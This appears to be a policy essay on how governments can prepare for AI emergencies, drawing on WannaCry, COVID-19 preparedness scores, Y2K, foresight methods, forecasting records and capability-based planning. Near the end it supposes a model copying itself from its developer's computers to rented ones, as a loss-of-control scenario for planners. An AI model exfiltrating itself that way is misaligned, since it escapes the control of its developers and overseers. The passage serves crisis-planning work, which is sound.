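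Britain's National Audit Office found that the Department of Health had a plan for a cyberattack, with roles for national and local bodies, but had never tested it locally (*Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS*, 2017). When the attack came, hospitals did not know whom to call, and some reported it to the police. Staff who had lost access to email used WhatsApp on their own phones.

The NHS knew about the danger before the attack. Its digital agency had warned trusts in March and April to install the Microsoft patch. The agency had also inspected the cybersecurity of 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve. The NHS also had a written plan, but it lacked the practice to carry it out.

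WannaCry led to some reform in Britain but very few new international rules, which Chatham House attributes to the lack of an international body responsible for such attacks. An AI incident that crossed borders might have a similar result, since national agencies could learn from it quickly while governments argued about which organisation should deal with it.

### Scoring countries for a pandemic

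COVID-19 was a far larger test of preparation. The World Health Organization (WHO) already had binding international health regulations and an emergency committee, and it declared an international emergency in January 2020. Governments then largely acted independently. The contrast with the financial crisis suggests that an existing institution helps most when it has its own money or legal powers, as central banks did and the WHO did not.

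Researchers could also compare countries, because the Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, just before the pandemic. The index uses public information to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 37 indicators. The indicators fall into six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating patients, keeping international commitments, and a "risk environment" that includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government.

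The first evidence from COVID-19 suggested that preparedness scores were a poor guide to how countries would fare. The United States had the highest score on the Global Health Security Index in 2019, at 83.5, and Britain was second with 77.9, yet both soon recorded some of the world's heaviest losses. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness*, a study of the first half of 2020, found that higher-scoring countries tended to record more COVID-19 deaths per million people, though the correlation was weak (0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1).

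Timing explains some of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that in Britain and the major countries of the European Union, higher scores on the index went with higher recorded death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates (−0.55). Early death tolls may have depended more on where the virus arrived first than on how well governments responded.

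There were two larger problems. The first was that countries with good laboratories and death records find more of their COVID-19 deaths, so good preparation can make a country look worse. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, note that countries with weak surveillance commonly counted only one in every 50 or 100 deaths. The second was that rich countries have older populations, and COVID-19 was much more dangerous for old people.

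To deal with the first problem, Ledesma and colleagues used excess deaths, the difference between all deaths during the pandemic and the number expected in normal times. For the second, they calculated

comparative mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ Σ (US COVID-19 death rate in an age group × the country's population in that group).

The ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the number of deaths it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. In an invented example, that rate is 0.05% for people under 65 and 1% for older people. Two countries each have 10 million people and 15,000 excess deaths, but 20% of people are 65 or over in the first and only 5% in the second. At American rates, the first would have lost 24,000 people and the second 9,750. Their ratios are about 0.6 and 1.5, so the younger country did much worse after accounting for age, even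 though both had the same number of excess deaths.

Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 after. The adjusted correlation accounts for about 15% of the variation between countries. The link also remained after adjusting for national income. A country that scored five points higher on the index had a ratio 0.21 lower on average (95% range 0.08 to 0.35).

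This is a considerable improvement on the early studies, but the result disappeared when the researchers replaced their estimates of excess deaths with those of the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on officially reported deaths. As the GHS Index website acknowledges, some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had helped to create the index. Age may also explain less than the researchers suggest. Madden (2026), in *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, found that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of a selection of countries, although the adjustment matters most in comparisons between old and young populations.

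### What the scores measure

The index may predict deaths partly because it measures how rich and well governed a country is. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker and no longer statistically significant in most years. This suggests that the index is less useful for comparing two countries of similar wealth than for comparing a rich country with a poor one. It does not prove that preparation was useless, because dividing 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect.

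PHCC, a public health research centre in New Zealand, reports that the index predicted excess deaths in countries with land borders but not in islands. Islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, an ability that counted for little in the index.

The separate indicators help distinguish having a plan from being able to use it. In the data of Ledesma and colleagues, the adjusted death ratio had a correlation of −0.23 with having a national plan for health emergencies, −0.37 with public confidence in government, and −0.60 with government effectiveness. These correlations do not adjust for income, and countries with effective governments tend to be rich. Even so, they give little support to the idea that writing a plan is the most important part of preparing.

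The results do not clearly show that practising a plan helps either. The indicator for exercising response plans had a correlation of only −0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero. This may be because public records can show that a government held an exercise, but not whether it corrected the weaknesses the exercise revealed.

### South Korea after MERS

South Korea's response to COVID-19 shows one way to correct those weaknesses. In May 2015 a man came home from the Middle East with MERS, a respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus, and visited several hospitals before doctors identified it. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. For more than two weeks the government refused to name the affected hospitals, so other patients kept going to them, and many South Koreans were furious.

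The government then changed the law to let health officials trace an infected person's movements through phone and bank card records, and to require them to tell the public where infected people had been. It also raised the status of the national disease control agency, hired more outbreak investigators and set up an emergency operations centre. A new procedure let companies supply diagnostic tests in an emergency before the tests had passed the usual approval process.

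In December 2019, South Korea's disease control agency rehearsed its response to a fictional family who had returned from China with an unknown pneumonia. On 27 January 2020, when the country had only four confirmed COVID-19 cases, officials met its test manufacturers and promised to approve their tests quickly. They approved the first on 4 February. By the end of the year, South Korea had recorded about 900 COVID-19 deaths, or 18 per million people, compared with more than 1,000 per million in the United States.

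South Korea had other advantages. Its only land border is closed, so it could control arrivals almost as an island can, and most people wore masks from the beginning. Memories of MERS probably also made people more willing to accept restrictions, which no law could have done. But the tracing sometimes compromised patients' privacy. Some official messages described patients' movements in so much detail that other people could identify them, and the country's human rights commission objected.

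The law and the exercise still explain part of the speed. Without the emergency approval procedure, the manufacturers would have had to wait for normal approval, whatever ministers wanted. But South Korea scored 70.2 in the 2019 index, well below Britain and the United States.

### Plans for a different disease

Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy was written for influenza. It assumed that nobody could stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so it paid little attention to mass testing, border controls or lockdowns. In 2016 more than 900 officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the report on the exercise concluded that Britain's plans and resources could not cope with a severe one. The government had carried out only part of the resulting advice when COVID-19 arrived. In its first report (2024), the public inquiry led by Heather Hallett concluded that Britain had prepared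 for the wrong pandemic, and that the government almost entirely abandoned its strategy once the COVID-19 pandemic began.

The strategy's mistake was to have no alternative for a disease that behaved differently from influenza. The focus on influenza was understandable, since it had caused the worst pandemic of the previous century. But British officials had rehearsed a MERS outbreak in 2016, and the national strategy remained a strategy for influenza.

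In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the US National Security Council wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks. It listed questions that officials should ask at each stage, including whether the country had enough protective equipment. The Trump administration considered the playbook outdated and did not follow it. In 2019, the government ran Crimson Contagion, a large exercise about an influenza virus from China, and found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge; agencies argued over the same question in early 2020.

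Britain's plan did not fit the disease, so it needed broader planning. The United States had usable advice, but its leaders set it aside, and a better document would not have solved that. Both governments held exercises that identified real weaknesses, then left many of them unfixed. A government that rehearsed an AI emergency could easily do the same, particularly if the fixes were expensive and the exercise attracted little attention.

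### The year 2000 problem

The year 2000 problem is a rare case in which a government knew the date of a possible emergency decades in advance. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so a computer might treat "00" as 1900. A payroll program could then miscalculate someone's age by a century, and a control system might shut down.

Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs in the late 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated the American cost at about $100 billion, of which the federal government paid more than $8 billion. Worldwide estimates commonly ran from $300 billion to $600 billion but were little more than informed guesses.

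Few systems failed badly on 1 January 2000. American intelligence agencies temporarily lost some of their ability to process satellite images, apparently because of a faulty repair. Alarms and monitoring equipment malfunctioned at Japanese nuclear plants without endangering anyone. In the most harmful known error, which took months to emerge, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

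The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary. Italy, Russia and other countries that had started late or spent much less had no worse problems than the United States or Britain, and many small American businesses that had done nothing also coped. If the danger had been as great as consultants claimed, some of these countries and businesses should have suffered badly.

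Engineers who worked on the repairs reply that they fixed many faults that would have stopped important systems. Martyn Thomas, who led a large international consultancy's work on the problem, has argued this for years. Late starters also benefited from other people's work, since they bought software that its makers had already corrected. Many of them depended less on computers, and they could concentrate on the repairs that others had found necessary.

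Quiggin's comparison is better evidence than the quiet New Year alone because it shows what happened to people who took fewer precautions. It is strongest as evidence against the expensive effort to check every minor system. It provides much less evidence about banks, telephone networks and power companies, since the important ones almost everywhere had made repairs. Most likely, the repairs to critical systems were necessary and much of the other work was not.

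The problem was also unusually easy to prepare for. Everybody knew the deadline and the cause, and each organisation could fix its own computers without waiting for a treaty. Directors who did nothing risked lawsuits, which encouraged them to act. With AI, nobody knows the date of a possible emergency, and experts disagree about what might cause it.

### How politicians use a crisis

Planning can also go wrong because a crisis gives power to people with aims of their own. In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), the political scientists Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe the aftermath of a crisis as a contest between politicians' rival accounts of how serious it was, who caused it and whether it shows that policy must change. Leaders try to keep their jobs while opponents try to blame them. People who want to change a policy present the crisis as proof that the policy failed, while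 the policy's defenders call the crisis a freak accident.

Boin and colleagues compared 15 cases and found that who won depended not only on the damage an event did but also on factors such as how long the leaders had been in office and who ran the official inquiry. Leaders generally did better when experts investigated than when politicians did. A dishonest account can fail. After bombs killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, the Spanish government blamed Basque separatists even as evidence pointed to Islamist extremists, and it lost the general election three days after the attack.

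The USA PATRIOT Act shows how a rushed law can contain powers that nobody examined properly. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. A House of Representatives committee had unanimously approved a more cautious version, but congressional leaders replaced it shortly before the vote, and many members had no time to read the new bill. The House passed it by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. The Justice Department had sought several of the law's surveillance powers before the attacks. Proposals prepared in advance therefore sped up this law too, which is a reason to ask who wrote a plan and who examined it before the emergency.

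Section 215 of the Act let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The National Security Agency used it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls, as Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. A federal oversight board reviewed the programme the following year and found no investigation into a threat to the United States in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

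Congress gave Section 215 of the Patriot Act an expiry date so that members would have to review it once the emergency had passed. They renewed it several times while the bulk collection of phone records under it was still secret, and ended that collection only in 2015, after the public had learned of it.

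## How far can governments foresee what AI will require?

Britain planned for an influenza pandemic, but the one that came was caused by a coronavirus. A government could also prepare for the wrong developments in AI, because nobody knows which abilities will come first or who will control them. Anticipatory governance uses foresight, public engagement and adaptable rules to steer a technology while that is still possible. Supporters think it lets officials prepare despite this uncertainty. Critics reply that it depends on predicting technology, which governments have usually done badly.

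### Where the idea comes from

David Guston, a political scientist, directed Arizona State University's centre on nanotechnology and society, which combined foresight and public engagement with its work inside laboratories. In *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), he described anticipation as building a capacity rather than making an accurate forecast. He compared it to lifting weights, which makes people stronger for tasks they have not foreseen.

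Leon Fuerth, who had been national security adviser to Vice President Al Gore, wanted to change how the White House made decisions, whereas Guston wanted to influence research while it was going on. Federal departments each dealt with their own part of an issue, and nobody was responsible for the long-term effects of the whole. In *Foresight and anticipatory governance* (2009), Fuerth proposed linking foresight directly to policy decisions, managing problems across departments, and checking results against expectations so that officials could correct a policy early.

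In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, published a framework that combines these ideas. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Steering AI's Future*, apply its five elements to AI:

- **Guiding values:** governments agree on principles, such as privacy and transparency, and developers build them into their systems.
- **Strategic intelligence:** officials monitor what AI is doing now and study what it might do later.
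- **Stakeholder engagement:** governments consult companies, experts and citizens while their answers can still affect the decision.
- **Agile regulation:** regulators use methods they can adjust, such as a "sandbox", which the OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* describes as a temporary legal opportunity to test new ideas.
- **International co-operation:** countries make their rules compatible.

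Most of the examples are the OECD's own projects, so they don't show whether any government decided differently because of them. One project, the AI Incidents Monitor, finds harms by scanning news reports, so it misses those that journalists don't report. An OECD expert group on the future of AI identified 21 possible benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy responses, then picked out priorities. A minister would still need to know which of those priorities make sense if AI develops unexpectedly.

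### A foresight exercise, step by step

A ministry drafting a law that requires safety tests for advanced AI models might begin by looking for early signs of change in research papers, incident reports and the price of computing power. Its officials might then conclude that the two most important uncertainties are whether progress will be fast or slow, and whether a few companies will control the best models or anyone will be able to download something nearly as good.

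Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four scenarios. Ten would give 1,024 (2¹⁰), so planners have to choose a few uncertainties. The officials write a short account of each scenario, then ask how three versions of the law would work in it.

| Version of the law | Slow progress, few developers | Fast progress, few developers | Slow progress, models widely available | Fast progress, models widely available |
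|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests above a fixed training cost | Works | Soon out of date | Misses cheaper models | Fails |
| Tests above a threshold the regulator can change | Works | Works if the regulator has enough staff | Reaches some developers | Mostly fails |
| Voluntary tests | May work | Competition discourages testing | Reaches only willing developers | Fails |

The table shows that an adjustable threshold is better than a fixed one in most scenarios, and that no version works well when progress is fast and models are widely available. The officials can therefore act without agreeing on which scenario is most likely. They revise the law to let the regulator change the threshold, and they add a plan to help hospitals and power companies protect themselves, since testing developers does little about a model already on thousands of computers.

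Finally, they decide what would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest observable signs, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks on their own, or automating more than half of AI research. Someone has to be responsible for watching for these signs and reopening the plan. Otherwise the findings may go unused, as many did after the American and British pandemic rehearsals.

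### What European experts expected

A ministry could use a Delphi survey to collect expert opinion for scenario planning. In a traditional Delphi, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, usually to move towards a consensus. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to study the future of European AI governance. They asked experts how probable and how desirable various developments were. They did not build scenarios, but answers like these can help planners choose them.

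The researchers invited 203 people and 29 took part: ten from think tanks and other non-governmental organisations, nine academics, seven EU policymakers and three people from industry. The first round, in April and May 2024, had 22 responses and covered the general direction of AI policy. The second, in May and June, had 19 and asked about specific measures. Seven of those 19 respondents were new, and participants were not shown the first round's results in full, so we cannot tell from the survey whether experts changed their minds after seeing what others thought.

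The experts agreed most about the pacing problem. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, and 86% thought this undesirable. While 86% considered strong global institutions for AI by 2030 desirable, only 28% expected them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts rated new ways for citizens to take part in EU decisions on AI at an average of 4.1 for desirability and 2.8 for probability. Ojanen and colleagues call this a "desirability-probability gap".

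They also agreed that the EU's AI Act would stay useful only if authorities could enforce it. They rated the importance of six ways to keep the Act up to date, and enough resources for enforcement scored highest, averaging 4.4 out of 5. Sandboxes scored lowest, at 3.4, although the OECD and the EU both promote them. In the second round, 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation.

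The experts agreed less about which AI systems and risks to regulate. Among them, 48% considered severe restrictions on larger models desirable and 24% considered them undesirable, while only 9% thought them likely within a few years. In the second round, 58% wanted the EU to regulate the computing power and chips behind AI, and 21% did not. Some experts worried mainly about the power of large companies and other near-term harms, and others about long-term threats to human survival.

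These percentages are imprecise because each respondent accounts for about five percentage points. Only one person from industry answered in the second round, so a more balanced panel might have opposed self-regulation less strongly. Ojanen and colleagues note that citizen participation came last when experts ranked five priorities, but the average ranks ranged only from 2.8 to 3.1, nearly a tie. The survey is more useful as a list of disagreements for a ministry to investigate than as a measure of what European experts think.

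### How forecasts of AI have fared

Planners still need some idea of how fast AI is improving. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a forecasting tournament for 169 people, some of them experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease and others "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* assesses the forecasts on the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to what AI went on to achieve.

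| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Rapid progress in language models contributed to all four mistakes, so they are partly related. Forecasters also sometimes overestimate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 32 times as much and the experts' 60 times.

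Individual forecasters did no better overall than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Combining forecasts helped considerably, but even the group's median did not clearly beat extending the trend, partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or slow changes. Still, officials have good reason to start from the trend and ask for evidence before departing from it. Winter and Bullock cite a warning from energy policy, where the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power's growth would level off, even as the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year, doubling in size about every three years.

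More recent forecasts of AI have also proved cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late-2025 survey in which the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, while the 2026 forecast implied about two.

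In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR, which measures these time horizons, reported a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The same experts gave 2050 as their median date for a demanding form of AGI, assuming it arrives this century, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2039. Their cautious short-term forecasts are a reason not to plan only for 2050, though they do not prove that date is too late.

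Forecasts about dangerous abilities are harder to judge. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters on when AI would match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median answer was after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it. The median specialist thought that this ability and several other possible AI abilities would each raise the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

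The fivefold increase is itself a forecast that nobody has been able to check. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that superforecasters predicted the results of a laboratory trial of AI assistance better than specialists in biosecurity or virology did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. AI can therefore reach a worrying test score years earlier than forecast without bringing the expected harm forward as well.

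Governments also cannot settle arguments about catastrophe by deferring to the best forecasters, because people's accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no relationship with their views on long-term risk. AI systems may make forecasting cheaper, since several now perform about as well as superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024, and success on questions that resolve within months is weak evidence of accuracy about events a decade away.

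### The case against early rules

Winter and Bullock believe that governments are bad at predicting technology and that mistaken rules are hard to remove. They argue that rules for poorly understood risks often prove useless or harmful, as with the American law on home taping. A mistaken rule can last because changing it takes another political effort, and because companies that have paid to comply may be glad that it keeps newcomers out. Regulators do sometimes correct themselves, as the National Institutes of Health did with recombinant DNA, but that agency could revise its guidelines without a new law.

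In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), Adam Thierer argued that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that they will cause serious harm. If regulators ban technologies because they might cause harm, society never learns what benefits they would have brought. These lost benefits are easy to overlook, because people don't notice the absence of a medicine or product that was never made. Thierer prefers to deal with harm through existing law, such as lawsuits and consumer protection, after experience has shown what the problem is.

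This argument is strong when mistakes are small and reversible. Courts can make a manufacturer compensate customers for a faulty product, which encourages it to be more careful. They can do much less if an AI system helps someone start an epidemic, since the damage could exceed anything the developer could pay. Waiting can also be as hard to reverse as a bad rule. One participant in the Policy Delphi warned that once people widely adopt a technology, the market might settle into an unsafe pattern that is even harder to change.

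Supporters of foresight also deny that they are trying to predict. Neither Guston's account nor the OECD's fits Winter and Bullock's description of supporters as optimistic about regulators' ability to foresee the course of technology. Perset and colleagues write that the aim is "not to 'get the future right'" but to widen the range of developments that officials consider. A scenario can expose a weakness in a policy even if the events it describes never happen. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

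Winter and Bullock accept that some anticipation is unavoidable. Their proposal to build the capacity to regulate later assumes that transformative AI may arrive and would probably have military uses. The remaining dispute is over how much a legislature should write into binding law before it has better evidence. Scenarios can improve that law, but the legislature must eventually choose one text, and it may still choose badly if none of the scenarios resembles what happens.

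The reply also makes foresight difficult to evaluate, because a set of scenarios can hardly be wrong in the way a forecast can. It is fairer to judge foresight by whether it changes anyone's decisions.

### Permanent bodies for foresight

The US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on the effects of technology. A board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports. In 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to use lie detectors more widely on government employees, one report reviewed the evidence and found little support for using them to screen people. Supporters of a 1988 law that stopped most private employers from using lie detectors for screening cited the report. This is fairly good evidence that the report had influence, but assessing a device already in use is easier than foreseeing the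 effects of a new one.

Although lawmakers had found the office useful, a new Republican majority ended its funding in 1995, partly to show that Congress would cut its own spending. Critics also complained that its reports often arrived too late for the votes they were supposed to inform. Congress later gave some of the office's work to the Government Accountability Office, its auditing agency.

Finland's parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are MPs, so elected politicians study long-term questions themselves. Once each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on these questions and the committee prepares parliament's response. This makes foresight part of the normal timetable and obliges ministers to take part. But the committee rarely handles bills, and it is hard to name a law that would have been different without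 it. It probably has the most influence on what politicians know and discuss.

Wales passed the Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015. The Act requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a Future Generations Commissioner to advise and review them. Public bodies must respond to the commissioner's recommendations, but the commissioner cannot overturn their decisions.

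The best-known test was a proposed motorway near Newport, expected to cost more than £1 billion. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, argued that it conflicted with the Act. A planning inspector recommended building it after a long public inquiry, but First Minister Mark Drakeford rejected it in June 2019. He said the government could not justify the cost, and he would have refused on environmental grounds even if it could. His second reason makes it plausible that the Act and the commissioner affected the decision. However, his predecessor, Carwyn Jones, had supported the road while the same Act was in force, so the change of leader may have mattered more.

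## What can be prepared without knowing what is coming?

A government that cannot tell which AI abilities will come first can still decide which officials would be in charge and hire people who would understand those abilities. Winter and Bullock build on this idea in their 2026 proposal for "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but make sure they could regulate quickly and competently later. The proposal is radical because governments would spend almost unlimited money and political capital on keeping their options open.

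Their case depends on four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what good and harm it will bring, or how society should handle them.
- A technology with such important civilian and military uses will need some government oversight.
- The institutions for that oversight take years to build, so a government that waits for the technology to exist will start too late.

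The second assumption is their reason for not writing detailed rules now, and the fourth is their reason for not simply waiting. The exact date matters less. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) mentions 15 years or so.

Someone could accept all four assumptions and still want strict rules immediately, because some harms are irreversible. Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the danger, since authoritarian states would continue the research, and that advanced AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. They also think that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. A severe warning shot could prove that political forecast wrong.

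### What they would build

Winter and Bullock's first priority is information. Companies would publish what they safely could and report more sensitive details, such as the results of internal safety tests, to a government office. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety policy was adequate and whether the company followed it. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers. Employees can often safely report illegal conduct, but developing a dangerous model may not be illegal. American railway workers already have legal protection when they report a hazardous condition, and AI workers could be given the same protection.

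They also recommend that governments employ more experts than current work requires. The United States could keep a "reserve corps" of specialists from private companies to advise it in an emergency. Governments should also set security standards for AI companies, because a state has little control over a model once a foreign power has stolen a copy. Compliance could be a condition of public contracts.

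Legal authority should be flexible. Legislatures could let an agency decide which models a law covers, or require companies to reduce a risk without telling them how. This weakens democratic accountability, because voters can remove legislators but not agency staff. Winter and Bullock accept some of that loss and would limit it with narrow mandates and oversight by elected officials. They also think Congress should not block state AI laws until it has decided what should replace them.

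### What readiness is worth

An invented example shows why preparation can be a good investment even if a crisis is unlikely. Suppose expert staff and testing facilities cost $1 billion a year for five years. Without them, the government would respond to a crisis three years late, and each year of delay would cost $200 billion. The government would therefore spend $5 billion to avoid a possible loss of $600 billion. If the capacity always works, it is worth buying when

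chance of a crisis × $600 billion > $5 billion,

which means a chance above about 0.8%.

The capacity might prove useless, perhaps because the experts prepared for the wrong problem or the crisis came before they were ready. The government might also abuse it. The break-even chance then becomes

(cost of capacity + expected cost of abuse) ÷ (chance that the capacity works × loss avoided).

In the table, "abuse" means a 10% chance of misuse that does $300 billion of damage, which adds $30 billion to the expected cost.

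| Assumption | Break-even chance of a crisis |
|---|---|
| The capacity always works, with no abuse | 0.8% |
| It works one time in four, with no abuse | 3.3% |
| It works one time in twenty, with no abuse | 16.7% |
| It always works, but with the risk of abuse | 5.8% |
| It works one time in four, with the risk of abuse | 23.3% |

Winter and Bullock claim that a measure would be worth its cost even with a 95% chance that the money was wasted. In this example, the measure is worth its cost only if the chance of a crisis is above about 17%. But they have much larger stakes in mind, and if the avoidable loss were $60 trillion, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%.

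Larger stakes don't reduce the risk of abuse, however, and a government that could control such a powerful technology could do far more damage by misusing it. The argument for almost unlimited spending therefore supports funding laboratories and salaries much more strongly than it supports new powers over companies or citizens. Sarma and colleagues add that an appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any precaution.

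### Which abilities would a government need?

Winter and Bullock say little about which abilities the new capacity should provide in a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to identify them, adapted from defence and emergency planning. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact. Britain's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away, so it may exclude much of what people fear from advanced AI.

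Under capability-based planning, officials imagine an event without first agreeing on how likely it is. Suppose a model copies itself from its developer's computers to rented ones. Officials would ask who would notice, which agency would be responsible and what legal powers it would need. They would repeat this for many different events and look for abilities that were useful across them.

Mengesha and colleagues considered four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To keep the set of crises varied, they divided each kind into eight combinations using three either-or distinctions, such as whether anyone intended the harm. Twelve of the 15 scenarios behind an earlier American list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism, so the list was weighted towards that threat.

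The researchers then paired actions with targets to define capabilities, such as containing an AI system already in use. For each scenario, raters judged whether a capability would apply, whether a competent government could use it without special preparation, and whether there was any substitute. They also scored its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can then choose a rule for setting priorities, such as a "no-regret" rule, which favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects.

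The pilot's results are illustrations, because it covered only 13 of 65 capabilities and the researchers did the rating themselves, with no more than two ratings for each. Twelve of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation before a crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries did best under most rules. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing systems already in use.

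If larger studies find the same pattern, Winter and Bullock's list would be incomplete. Most of their measures would help in almost any future, but a government might also need a power that is needed in few scenarios and could do great damage if misused.

Gaps could also be damaging because some loss-of-control scenarios require 12 of the 13 capabilities at once. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all of them would work only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). As inexpensive first steps, Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments choose a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check whether officials already have working relationships with the companies and foreign regulators they would need.

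### Triggers

Mengesha and colleagues identify what a government should be able to do, but not when it should invest in or use those abilities. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then commitments", rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs. A legislature that writes one must specify what to measure, who makes the decision, what power the trigger grants and when that power expires. The drafts below are invented.

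| Question | Weak draft | Stronger draft |
|---|---|---|
| What is measured? | "Dangerous" AI | A model's result on a named test, confirmed by two independent evaluators |
| Who decides? | "The government" | The head of the testing agency, who must publish reasons within a week |
| What power follows? | "All necessary measures" | Inspection of the model and a delay to its release |
| When does it lapse? | No date | After 30 days, unless the legislature extends it |

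The measure used to trigger a policy should suit that policy. For example, a rise in unemployment might trigger help for workers. But that trigger would achieve little if no programme existed to pay or retrain people, and Sarma and colleagues note that setting one up can take years.

Policy researchers also disagree about whether emergency powers should take effect automatically. Chatham House recommends powers that come into force under predefined conditions. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as "trip wires", because people dispute what a threshold means once AI reaches it, and the right response depends on the circumstances. They note that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other remarkable milestones without dramatic changes in policy. This is weak evidence against legal triggers, since no law required anyone to act when AI reached those milestones.

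False alarms are a better reason for caution. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It would flag 18 dangerous models and 49 harmless ones, so only 27% of the alarms would be correct. A law could therefore make further inspection automatic but require an official to decide on anything more restrictive.

A trigger can also come too late. If a test detects an ability only after a company has released the model, a power to delay the release is useless. Security tests therefore have to happen before release, which requires access to unreleased models. Sarma and colleagues also advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they consider being caught unprepared far worse than building testing facilities too soon.

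Companies have their own triggers, but outsiders can't depend on them. Mengesha and colleagues report that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody can reliably confirm when a model has crossed one. Companies can also change their policies. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on what its rivals verifiably do. A trigger set in law would be harder to abandon. Officials could still ignore it, but requiring them to explain publicly why they had not acted would at least make their inaction visible.

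### Off-the-shelf plans

An off-the-shelf plan is a law, treaty text or procedure that people draft in advance and keep ready until a government can adopt it. Chatham House's main example is the amendment that added hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs, to the Montreal Protocol.

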